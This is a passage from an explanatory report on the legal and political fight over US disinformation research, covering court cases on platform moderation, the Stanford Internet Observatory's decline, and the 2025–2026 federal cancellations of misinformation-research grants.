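The counts are minimums, because X's search function returns only some of the matching posts. The reporters also collected the full timelines of a few people they already knew to be active, including Benz, Taibbi and Shellenberger. This makes those people look more dominant than they would in a random sample, but does not affect the comparison among them. The study openly criticizes the theory and discloses that one of its authors had worked on a State Department grant. Taibbi told the reporters that he had defended censored people on the left as well as the right, and did not see censorship as a partisan issue.

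### Subpoenas and the fate of the Stanford group

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and created a subcommittee on the "weaponization of the federal government", with Jordan as its chair. The subcommittee demanded records from Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions. DiResta says she and her colleagues handed over thousands of documents and sat for hours of recorded interviews. Investigators also looked into organisations outside universities, such as the Global Disinformation Index in London, which rates websites for disinformation.

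The subcommittee published a 104-page staff report on the partnership in November 2023. According to InfluenceWatch, the staff accused the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security of outsourcing censorship to the Stanford group. Jordan's staff also released the partnership's tickets, so both sides could use them as evidence.

Stamos left the Observatory that month. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract and that others on the team of eight had been told to look for work elsewhere. The group would do no more research on elections. Jordan responded on X, "Free speech wins again!"

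The Stanford Internet Observatory disputed this account, denying in a statement that the university had "shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". It said its founding grants would soon run out and it was looking for new money. It said it would continue its work on child safety, its journal and its annual conference under a new faculty director, Jeff Hancock. It also promised further research on the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election, and expressed concern about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

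Funding problems and political pressure are hard to separate in the Observatory's case. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) cited a report that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. The institutions under investigation had also spent millions of dollars on lawyers. DiResta wrote in 2026 that Stanford had closed the Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. Stanford said the group would continue in a different form, but the partnership announced on its website that it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones.

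### The critics' best case

The critics have stronger evidence than the figure of 22 million tweets. Federal officials did press platforms to remove lawful posts. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI had violated the First Amendment by coercing or encouraging platforms, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri (5th Circuit)*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Jordan in an August 2024 letter that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company to remove Covid posts, including jokes. He added that Meta had made the final decisions.

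Researchers also recommended removals, although Stanford denied it. The university said in a fact sheet that the partnership "did not make recommendations to the platforms about what actions they should take". But Stanford News reported in *Disinformation investigators*, an article about the student analysts, that in clear cases the partnership "will recommend the post be removed". A federal judge later found such recommendations in the tickets. The fact sheet was wrong on this point, and people who already distrusted the researchers had good reason to resent the denial.

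Some of the posts that platforms or researchers acted against were true or open to debate. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, when President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origins. The Virality Project, a sister project of the Election Integrity Partnership, tracked rumours about Covid vaccines, including some that nobody could yet confirm or refute. In one email that Taibbi published, the project listed "stories of true vaccine side effects" among the kinds of content platforms might want to hear about. Stanford replied that the project had only asked platforms which categories interested them and had never asked them to remove posts about side effects.

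The election project faced a similar difficulty. Its analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of their tickets. In the other cases, the claim had attracted too little attention, could not easily be checked, or was something like a call to violence. Some posts described real events, such as discarded ballots, but exaggerated their importance. Deciding whether a true story is framed misleadingly takes judgment, and the people making those decisions were in direct contact with the platforms.

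The partnership's own account of its purpose also helps the critics. *The Long Fuse* explains that the First Amendment would probably put false claims from Americans beyond the reach of law enforcement, and that intelligence agencies could not properly study them. The partnership saw this as a "critical gap" for private organisations to fill, while the critics saw a limit on government power that officials should have respected. They argue that an official who cannot lawfully suppress a post should not be able to pass it to a university, which then recommends that a company take it down, an arrangement that lets each participant say that someone else made the decision.

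Defenders answer that telling a company that a post seems to break its rules is protected speech, and that any user can do the same. Platforms ignored most of what the partnership sent them. Officials may also argue with a company as long as they do not coerce it. Under these arguments, the effect of each contact matters, because a suggestion that a platform can freely reject is very different from an order. The courts have spent much of their time on this question.

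### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration in 2022. The users included Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the federal government from contacting platforms about moderating protected speech. He wrote that if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history".

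The Fifth Circuit narrowed Doughty's order considerably, although it agreed that several agencies had probably broken the law. It removed the State Department from the order after finding no sign that its officials had flagged particular posts for censorship. Some of Doughty's other evidence was also weak. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* points to an angry email from a White House official that Doughty had treated as evidence of coercion. The official was complaining that Biden's Instagram account could not gain new followers.

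On 26 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury traceable to the defendant that a court could remedy. Because an injunction controls future conduct, the plaintiffs also had to show that the same kind of injury was likely to happen again.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no "concrete link" between officials' actions and the restrictions on the plaintiffs, as Howe reported in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Hines had the strongest case of any plaintiff, according to the Federalist Society's summary, but her evidence was still too weak. Barrett also called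 some of Doughty's factual findings "clearly erroneous".

Justice Alito (2024), dissenting in *Murthy v. Missouri*, thought that Hines had shown enough for the Court to decide her claim, and that the officials' conduct was unconstitutional. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined him. He warned that officials would learn from the ruling that they could get away with subtle coercion. His warning is a serious objection to the traceability test because users rarely learn why a platform has restricted them, and private pressure leaves them little evidence.

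The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts. On his first day back in office, President Trump declared in an executive order that the Biden administration had censored Americans, and in March 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement with the plaintiffs. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. It also bars them from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions.

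The settlement does not conclude that the government censored protected speech, although the office of Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and was now a senator, announced that it "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". The government admitted no wrongdoing, and the restrictions last ten years and protect only the individual plaintiffs and officials of the two states, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*. By then the parties largely agreed with one another, so they settled without testing the evidence at trial.

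The decree still allows much of what the critics had objected to. Agencies may give companies information "that the companies are free to use as they wish", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. They may also say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they do not threaten the platform.

### Hines v. Stamos

In May 2023, Hines and Hoft also sued the researchers, represented by America First Legal, an organisation founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller. The defendants included Stamos, DiResta, Stanford, Graphika, the Atlantic Council and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington. The complaint called their projects "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history" and sought damages for a large class of users.

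This case tested the charge against researchers more directly than Murthy, in which the defendants were officials. It went to the same judge, Doughty, who had been sympathetic to the plaintiffs in Murthy. In December 2024 he refused to dismiss the case and let the plaintiffs gather evidence about whether the court had jurisdiction. America First Legal announced the decision under the word "VICTORY".

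On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the case for lack of standing. Hines had argued that the Virality Project caused Facebook to restrict her groups. The evidence showed that her content had appeared in only one ticket, which belonged to the election project. An outside tip had included her page in a list, and the analyst who reviewed it marked it out of scope because it had no election-related content. Doughty found no evidence that anyone had reported her post to Facebook, writing that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar." Facebook had told Hines that she had broken its rules on inauthentic behaviour.

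Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets from the two projects involved The Gateway Pundit or its social media accounts, and in some of them the researchers recommended that platforms remove posts. The platforms sometimes replied only that they were reviewing a post, and sometimes that they had found no violation. Other tickets recorded that the platform had acted, including one in which Facebook had labelled the post hours before the researchers reported it.

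Doughty concluded that the tickets did not show the platforms had acted against Hoft because of the researchers' reports. The defendants acknowledged that platforms "sometimes took action after EIP sent them information", but argued that the companies were applying their own rules. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, after the election project had finished monitoring. The researchers' files contained no communication with Twitter about him in the period before the suspension.

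Doughty also agreed with the defendants that the evidence confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that either project had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. He first dismissed the case with prejudice, which would have barred the plaintiffs from refiling it. He then issued a second order, without explanation, that allowed them to refile.

Other suits against Stanford have ended without a ruling for the plaintiffs. In Dressen v. Flaherty, people who say Covid vaccines injured them sued federal officials and Stanford over restrictions on their posts. The judge dismissed the claims against Stanford because the complaint did not connect the university to the restrictions, as Goldman explains in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*. The conservative radio host Wayne Allyn Root withdrew a similar suit against Stanford and several platforms in January 2026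 but kept the right to refile it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026).

### What a dismissal for lack of standing decides

The Supreme Court decided Murthy on standing, so it did not rule on whether Biden officials violated the First Amendment, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Lack of Standing in Murthy v. Missouri* pointed out the same day. Defenders of the researchers are wrong if they treat the ruling as a finding that officials behaved properly.

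Such a dismissal can still settle important facts, because judges must examine the evidence of who caused the injury. In Murthy, the plaintiffs collected some 20,000 pages of documents but could not connect the officials' conduct to specific restrictions well enough to get an injunction. In Hines, the plaintiffs wanted compensation for past harm, so they did not need to predict future censorship. They lost because they could not link the researchers to that harm. This is a stronger result for the researchers, but it covers only two plaintiffs and does not rule out that other users lost posts because of a ticket.

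In O'Handley v. Weber (2023), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled on whether officials may report posts to platforms. California's election security office had flagged a lawyer's tweet about election fraud to Twitter. The court accepted that the lawyer had standing to sue the state, but held that officials had not violated the First Amendment by reporting his tweet, because Twitter remained free to ignore the report. In Hines, Doughty contrasted that case with the one before him, in which nobody had reported Hines's post. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would protect private researchers even more clearly than officials, since the First Amendment does not restrict private speech.

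### X's suits against its critics

Musk presented his purchase of Twitter as a victory for free speech, but the company later sued organisations that had criticised it. Type Investigations counted at least three suits against groups that reported on hate speech on the platform or campaigned against it, and said courts had since dismissed them all.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from X to show that the company was leaving up content that broke its rules. X accused the centre of obtaining the data illegally and driving away advertisers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal judge dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s lawsuit against nonprofit researchers* reports that the judge dismissed the suit, finding that X wanted to punish the centre for criticising it. X had tried to avoid the strict requirements for proving defamation by relying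 on a contract term that banned automated data collection.

The ruling matters for bot research because that research depends on collecting posts in bulk. However, the ruling does not give researchers a general right to collect posts this way, and a company can still restrict access to its data in other ways.

### The "GEC files"

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to publish evidence that his department had helped to censor Americans. The records came from the Global Engagement Center (GEC), which had been set up to counter foreign propaganda and which Congress had already defunded. On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, posted some of the records on X in a 19-message thread.

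Rogers argued that the centre wanted to act against Americans' political speech but was allowed to deal only with foreign propaganda. She wrote that its workaround was to "[o]utsource the censorship work to university labs and NGOs" through the Election Integrity Partnership. She described the partnership as a "government censorship-by-proxy operation" in which the centre had been "heavily involved", and said the centre aimed to get platforms to remove posts.

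The documents were less new than Rogers suggested. DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, pointed out that Jordan's subcommittee had published the relevant tickets in November 2023. The centre had submitted 15 tips, about 2% of the partnership's tickets, and the partnership's analysts raised only nine of them with technology companies. According to DiResta, none of the 15 contained a request to remove anything, and 13 named a specific foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik.

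DiResta helped to run the partnership, so she has an obvious interest in this reading, but anyone can check her counts against the published tickets. Her counts are hard to reconcile with the claim of heavy involvement. Rogers also cited the 475,581 tweets that the partnership had "tracked" on one of the subjects the centre had raised. The researchers arrived at that number, like Benz's 22 million, by counting related tweets after the election. They had not reported those tweets to Twitter.

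Rogers's best evidence was a ticket about leaked video calls that left-wing activists and federal employees had held shortly before the election. Edited clips had spread online as supposed proof of a planned coup. A GEC analyst came across the tweets while looking for foreign propaganda and wrote that, because Americans might be involved, "I am unable to investigate the tweets or videos further." The analyst sent them to the partnership, saying that foreign media were likely to pick them up. Three days later, the same analyst filed another ticket showing that Sputnik had picked them up.

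This ticket partly supports Rogers, because a federal employee who was not allowed to investigate Americans' posts gave them to a private group that could. DiResta replies that the State Department's lawyers had approved the centre's participation during Trump's first term, and that the analyst was concerned about foreign amplification. Neither point answers the objection that officials should not pass domestic political speech to outsiders for scrutiny. But the quoted note contains no request for a platform to remove the posts, and to show censorship, Rogers would need evidence that the partnership had made such a request and that the platform had removed the posts because of it.

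## How did the charge become federal policy in 2025 and 2026?

President Trump made the censorship charge official policy in an executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order did not mention research, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) cited it three months later when ending funding for work against misinformation. Most of the grants NSF then cancelled concerned diversity, and only a small share dealt with online manipulation.

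### The executive order

Trump began Executive Order 14149, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), by accusing the Biden administration of having "trampled free speech rights", often through "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies, under the guise of combating misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation". The last term usually means true information presented misleadingly or used to cause harm. Seven months earlier, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court had left open whether Biden officials broke the law.

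The order's instructions are narrower than the accusation. It bars federal officials from engaging in or facilitating conduct "that would unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen", and agencies from spending public money on it. Trump also told the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years and recommend "remedial actions".

Taken literally, the order changed little, because the First Amendment already applied. The order does not define misinformation, and a final clause prevents anyone from using it to sue the government. Its effect depended on how broadly agencies read "facilitate". WBHM's *A White House order claims to end ‘censorship.’ What does that mean?* reported experts' concern that the administration would use the order to punish civil servants and researchers who study propaganda.

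They had some reason to worry. In a December 2022 campaign video, Trump had proposed that universities that had flagged social media posts for removal lose federal research money for at least five years. The order contains no such penalty.

### How NSF turned the order into a funding rule

On 18 April 2025, NSF (2025) published a statement of priorities signed by its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan. The signed text is about widening participation in science and does not mention misinformation. The rule on misinformation is further down the same web page, in the frequently asked questions. A former NSF programme director pointed this out in *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, adding that Panchanathan resigned a few days later.

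NSF's answer on misinformation has two sentences. The first repeats the executive order's language and commits NSF not to "prioritize" proposals that would unconstitutionally abridge a citizen's speech. The second is much broader and rules out support for research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or malinformation that "could be used to infringe on" citizens' protected speech in a way that advances "a preferred narrative" about important public issues.

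The order applies only if somebody abridges someone's speech. By changing "would" to "could", NSF made it enough that somebody might later use the research for that purpose, and an official could misuse almost any finding about how people communicate. The sentence could also mean either that NSF excludes only the research most open to abuse or that it considers all research against misinformation open to abuse. NSF acted on the broader reading, since elsewhere on the page it listed "misinformation/disinformation", without qualification, among the subjects of the awards it was terminating.

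As written, the rule should not cover most bot detection, which looks for automation rather than false claims. The rule protects the speech of American citizens, but many of the networks that researchers study are run from abroad. A tool that finds cryptocurrency spam like the fox8 accounts' posts has little to do with public debate.

An official who wanted to exclude such work could still find grounds. Detectors make mistakes, so the government could in theory press a platform to suspend citizens whom a detector had wrongly marked as bots. Researchers have also promoted bot detection as a remedy for misinformation, as the Truthy team did in 2010. A project's risk of exclusion therefore depended partly on how its abstract described it.

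NSF refused to consider appeals of its decisions, on the grounds that it was not accusing anyone of misconduct or of breaking the terms of a grant. It also began returning new proposals that did not match its priorities, in some cases after outside scientists had already reviewed them. When researchers asked which words to avoid, NSF replied, "There is not a list of words."

Misinformation research had started to disappear from NSF's programmes before Trump took office. In *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, Bainbridge (2025) compared successive calls for proposals from the agency's main cybersecurity programme. That programme had funded 22 of the 73 awards with "disinformation" in their abstracts. Its 2023 call invited studies of how people create and spread false information online. The replacement, announced on 5 December 2024, a month after the election, did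 not mention the subject. Bainbridge thought politics had played a role in the redesign.

### How many grants NSF cancelled

NSF began cancelling grants on the day it published the rule. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, had been at the agency since 14 April. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, several people familiar with the agency believed DOGE was behind the cuts.

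Published totals vary widely, mostly because the cancellations continued for weeks. The Star's *US anti-disinformation guardrails fall in Trump's first 100 days* (2025) gave DOGE's figure, while Nextgov/FCW used a leaked spreadsheet. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed a public dataset of the April cancellations. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, used a list kept by two researchers, and Bainbridge used the list NSF eventually published.

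| Cancellations in 2025 | Source | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, from 18 April | DOGE, in The Star | 402 | $233 million "saved" |
| First wave, from 18 April | Nextgov/FCW | about 430 | about $328 million |
| All of April | Thimons | 1,041 | over $613 million |
| Up to 15 May | Myers | over 1,400 | over $1 billion |
| Up to 23 May | NSF's list, in Bainbridge | 1,752 | not given |

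DOGE's and Nextgov/FCW's figures for the first wave differ by about 28 grants and $95 million. The extra grants would have to average more than $3 million each to explain the dollar gap, so the two sources probably counted the money differently. DOGE may have left out some of what NSF had already paid.

The full value of a cancelled grant also overstates the loss, because researchers have usually spent part of the money. Grant Witness, an independent project that tracks cancelled grants, estimates the unspent part. Its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) gave a total of $692.96 million for NSF, and Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026) reported that the project's total was $762.46 million in June. Scott attributed the new total to a change of method rather than to new cuts. The project now uses the amount unspent when a grant was first disrupted.

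Bainbridge's search gives the best estimate of how many of these grants concerned misinformation. He found 314 NSF abstracts containing "misinformation", "disinformation" or both. NSF had cancelled 68 of those grants, about 4% of its list, and most of the others had already finished. The count is rough because it includes projects in which false information was a side issue and misses studies of fake accounts that used neither word.

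Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* identified 136 grants, worth $93.9 million, that the rule might affect. Indicator wrote to every lead researcher and confirmed that NSF had cancelled at least 25 of the grants, worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent. Only about a fifth of the researchers had replied, so Indicator estimated the real loss at roughly $30 million.

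That estimate is probably too high. The confirmed grants had about $300,000 left on average, so a loss of $30 million would require about 100 cancellations. People who had lost a grant also had more reason to reply. Applying the same average to Bainbridge's 68 grants gives about $20 million, a small part of the total cuts but a large sum for one field.

### What happened to research on fake accounts

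One of the cancelled grants funded work closely related to the study of social bots. Researchers at Kent State University in Ohio were examining how malign actors pose as ordinary users to manipulate information on social media. Myers reported the cancellation but not the size of the grant. As described, the work concerns deception about who is speaking, which is different from misinformation, so the cancellation suggests that NSF also applied its rule to research on fake personas.

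A project led by Gianluca Stringhini is even closer to bot detection. Its abstract, published in Boston University's *Research on Concurrent Inauthentic Account and Narrative Detection*, describes accounts that appear to belong to real people but are partly automated. Existing detectors look for either typical behaviour or typical words, and operators evade them by changing both. Stringhini's team planned to identify the stories that known fake accounts tell, use those stories to find new accounts, and learn how the new accounts behave.

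The university's page for this award records no cancellation or loss. The abstract mentions scams, false advertising and threats, but not misinformation or disinformation, so a search for those two words would have missed it. The Kent State and Boston projects studied similar deception, so if officials selected grants through such a search, much could have depended on an abstract's wording.

The Pentagon cancelled some larger awards. Its list of awards to be terminated, dated 24 March 2025, included $2.1 million for research on "malign influence campaigns on social media" and nearly $4 million for a project on disinformation and adversaries' influence operations (Department of Defense, 2025). The first was due to end in 2026, but the second was to run until 2029, so most of its money was probably unspent.

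Both came from the Minerva Research Initiative, which the Pentagon started in 2008 to fund social science relevant to national security. One Minerva study, finished in 2024, documented how Russia stirred up anti-American feeling in foreign media before it invaded Ukraine. It is hard to see how such research threatens the speech of American citizens. The Pentagon had also said that its cuts to social science were partly meant to save money.

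Another Defense Department grant, worth $1.7 million, went to the University of Iowa in 2023. *CLAS faculty receive $1.7 million grant* (Linder, 2023) described plans to study how influence campaigns spread and which users and platforms are most vulnerable to them. *Federal funding cuts strip millions from Iowa's research universities* (Miller, 2025) used the same line of research as its opening example.

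NSF cancelled several grants shortly before they were due to end. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Adam Berinsky and David Rand were studying why people believe false claims and how to correct them. The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025) reported that their team had spent $513,101 of an $881,188 grant with ten weeks left, which put about $368,000 at risk. Bainbridge found three linked grants for collecting data on disinformation that NSF cancelled at about the time they were due to finish.

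Some of the cancellations look like mistakes even by the administration's standards. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado lost a grant to teach people about artificial intelligence, apparently because of a single word in the abstract (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). Her colleague Eric Wustrow lost a grant to help internet users in China get around censorship. He told Myers that officials might have seen the word "censorship" and assumed he supported it.

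### Cancellations at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had begun cancelling similar work earlier in April. Myers counted at least a dozen cancelled projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including studies of how such claims undermine treatment for cancer, HIV and Covid-19.

One of the grants NIH ended belonged to Briony Swire-Thompson, a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies why people believe false claims about cancer. NIH told her on 2 April that it was ending the grant because it was "research to influence the public's opinion", according to *Trump's team, often accused of spreading misinformation, slashes misinformation research* in Science. That reason would also rule out much ordinary public health research, such as testing which leaflets persuade people to stop smoking.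 Researchers have since challenged NIH's terminations in a proposed class action, according to *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told* in Law360.

### The case for the cuts

Supporters of the policy point first to the pressure that Biden officials put on platforms. In a memo explaining the policy, the House Republican Policy Committee cited a congressional report's conclusion that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation rules as a direct result of that pressure. It also cited the Surgeon General's alleged attempt to remove "true information about side effects" of vaccines. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the same charge against research grants, calling misinformation research "taxpayer funded censorship".

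Conservative news sites named particular projects. The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) singled out Course Correct, a University of Wisconsin–Madison project awarded $5 million by NSF starting in 2022. The project had built a dashboard to help journalists find false claims about vaccines and elections. A university spokesman said the project, since renamed Chime In, avoided content moderation, but acknowledged that it used sponsored posts to send verified facts to groups its team thought needed them. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported on a cancelled fellowship at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, one of the four partners in the Election Integrity Partnership.

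Course Correct is a good example for the critics because a federally funded team was deciding which political and medical claims needed correcting, and for whom. That is close to what Ajit Pai objected to in 2014. It is not an example of censorship, since sponsored posts add speech and do not remove any. Someone who agrees with Pai can support ending such grants without believing that any researcher silenced anyone.

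In its own, more modest defence, NSF wrote that it had always set its priorities within the policies of Congress, the administration and its director. No scientist has a right to a grant, and an elected government may reasonably prefer to fund quantum computing over the study of rumours. This is a stronger argument for declining new proposals than for cancelling grants that NSF had already awarded after merit review.

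### How the researchers answered

Researchers replied that the government had confused studying false claims with removing them. Myers reported that none of the grant abstracts the New York Times reviewed called for censoring content. Indicator found no project that appeared to work directly with a platform to remove posts. Drew Margolin of Cornell University had been looking for ways for people to deal with harassment and misinformation without moderators or regulators. "The irony is it's like a free speech way of addressing speech," he said in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*.

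Abstracts are limited evidence, because researchers write them to win support and are unlikely to propose censorship in one. Truthy's researchers did not propose removing accounts in their abstract either, yet they hoped Twitter would act on their findings. But the government made the accusation, and it has not identified a cancelled project that led to the removal of anyone's lawful speech. Indicator pointed out that some NSF-funded research may have had the opposite effect, since X cites several misinformation scholars in its explanation of Community Notes, which leaves misleading posts up.

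The NSF funded such research under both Trump and Biden. Indicator counted 174 NSF awards mentioning misinformation or disinformation under the first Trump administration and 207 under Biden. The former NSF programme director wrote that scientists had reviewed every project in her field for merit and public value, and that cancelling them was the real censorship. Her charge is also open to an objection, because researchers who lose a grant remain free to publish. The central question in court became whether ending a grant can nonetheless violate the First Amendment.

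### Thakur v. Trump

The most important case began on 4 June 2025, when six University of California researchers sued over grants that federal agencies had ended by form letter. None of the six studied social media. On 23 June, Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate the grants of all University of California researchers in a similar position. NSF restored 114 awards by the end of the month.

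Her 2025 opinion in *Thakur v. Trump*, in the Northern District of California, contradicted what NSF had told researchers about its choice of words. The agencies admitted they had flagged grants on "blacklisted topics" by searching for keywords or reading titles. By then they had cancelled $324 million in grants to the university.

NSF soon suspended grants at the university's Los Angeles campus, and Lin ruled on 12 August that this violated the injunction. The Northern District of California's second *Thakur v. Trump* injunction (2025), issued in September, described that ruling and extended the protection to grants from the Pentagon, NIH and the Department of Transportation.

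Lin had found that terminating researchers' grants by form letter, without a specific explanation, was probably arbitrary, which would violate the law on how agencies make decisions. She had also found that terminating grants under Trump's orders against diversity programmes probably violated the First Amendment.

Only the second argument succeeded on appeal. In *Thakur v. Trump*, decided on 26 May 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by singling out grants for the views they seemed to express on diversity and environmental justice. But the judges reversed the injunction for the form-letter group, reasoning that a researcher who asks for payment under a grant is in essence making a contract claim, which a federal district court usually cannot hear. Such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and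 does not normally order agencies to resume a project.

This split limits how much the case can help research on online manipulation. The plaintiffs blamed the cancellations on at least eight executive orders, but not on the order on federal censorship. A California researcher whose misinformation grant was cancelled by form letter would therefore probably belong to the group that lost on appeal, unless the project also dealt with diversity. The case covers only researchers at the University of California, so it never protected those at Kent State, MIT and Vanderbilt.

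The reasoning could still help them in a case of their own. In July 2026, NSF, the Pentagon, NIH and other agencies agreed to a statement of facts to avoid handing over internal records. The agencies admitted choosing grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a timeline by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. *White House admits it used keywords* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reported that the search terms included vaccine hesitancy and Covid-19 as well as diversity and gender.

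Courts generally give the government more freedom to choose which subjects it funds than to punish a point of view, so it matters a great deal whether NSF's rule restricts a subject or a viewpoint. It looks more like a restriction on viewpoint, because it excludes research "with the goal of combating" misinformation but would apparently allow a study that set out to show the harm done by fact-checking. The government could still argue that misinformation is a subject, like oceanography.

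The administration argues that the distinction should not matter. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asks the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment stops the government from "considering the viewpoints furthered by academic research". The administration's lawyers also told Lin that the amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. This argument has some force because reviewers must judge proposals' content to rank them, but it is less convincing for grants that had already been awarded and that officials later picked out with a word search.

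On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, which leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). About a billion dollars in grants was at stake, according to CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). The refusal is not a ruling on the merits and does not bind courts in other parts of the country. The injunction is also preliminary, and in July the plaintiffs asked Lin for a final judgment that the terminations were unconstitutional.

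### New suspensions in 2026

By the spring of 2026, outright cancellations at NSF had become rare, and Grant Witness recorded none in the week of its March report. But in April, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Ross (2026) pointed out in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that NSF had cancelled two of the 18 grants in 2025 and then restored them because of the Thakur case.

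Ross suspected that the agency was looking for a new way to act against a university that had beaten it in court. The grants covered many subjects, so they are not evidence of a further attack on misinformation research in particular. In May, NSF also terminated a grant outright for the first time since 2025, which appeared to concern diversity.

Suspensions are harder to track than terminations because they do not appear in public grant records, even if they last indefinitely. NSF had not updated its public list of terminated grants since June 2025. Ross also noted that new grants had "slowed to a trickle". This slowdown could affect the field more than the cancellations, and no injunction about existing grants can reverse it.

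### The State Department's offices against foreign propaganda

Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, closed the State Department's remaining office for countering foreign disinformation on 16 April 2025, two days before NSF published its rule. He accused the office of having spent millions of dollars on silencing Americans. Its larger predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, had lost its legal authority on 23 December 2024, when Congress let it expire after Republicans opposed an extension. The department had moved some of the center's staff to the smaller office.

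The best evidence for his complaint was the centre's $100,000 grant to the Global Disinformation Index, which advised advertisers about risky news sites and had given poor ratings to several American conservative ones. The grant was for work on disinformation abroad, but the owners of those sites understandably resented it. However, neither the Fifth Circuit's ruling nor the "GEC files" showed the department flagging posts for censorship.

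Other agencies withdrew from the same work. Myers reported that the FBI had closed its unit for tracking foreign influence operations, and that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, faced a $491 million cut that the administration linked to the agency's work on election misinformation and foreign propaganda. Researchers who trace a network of fake accounts to a foreign government now have fewer federal offices to report it to.

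### Visa bans

The administration also used immigration law against people it accused of censorship. In May 2025, Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. A State Department cable dated 2 December instructed consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had been involved in content moderation, fact-checking or work on misinformation, and to consider refusing those who had taken part in censoring protected speech in the United States.

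On 23 December, the department barred five Europeans whom Rubio accused of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions they opposed. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the European Union's law on digital platforms. The others were Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued without success; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

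None of the five was known for research on bots. Breton had been a regulator, and the others had campaigned for platforms or advertisers to act against certain content, so the administration's description of them had some basis. But the First Amendment would protect an American who did the same.

Ahmed had the most to lose, because he lived in the United States as a permanent resident with his American wife and child. He sued Rubio and other officials on 24 December, arguing that they were trying to deport him for his speech. The next day, Judge Vernon Broderick of the federal court in Manhattan temporarily barred the government from detaining or removing him. The order did not cover the other four, who were outside the country, and American courts rarely review visa refusals.

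## By what routes can pressure change what is studied and published?

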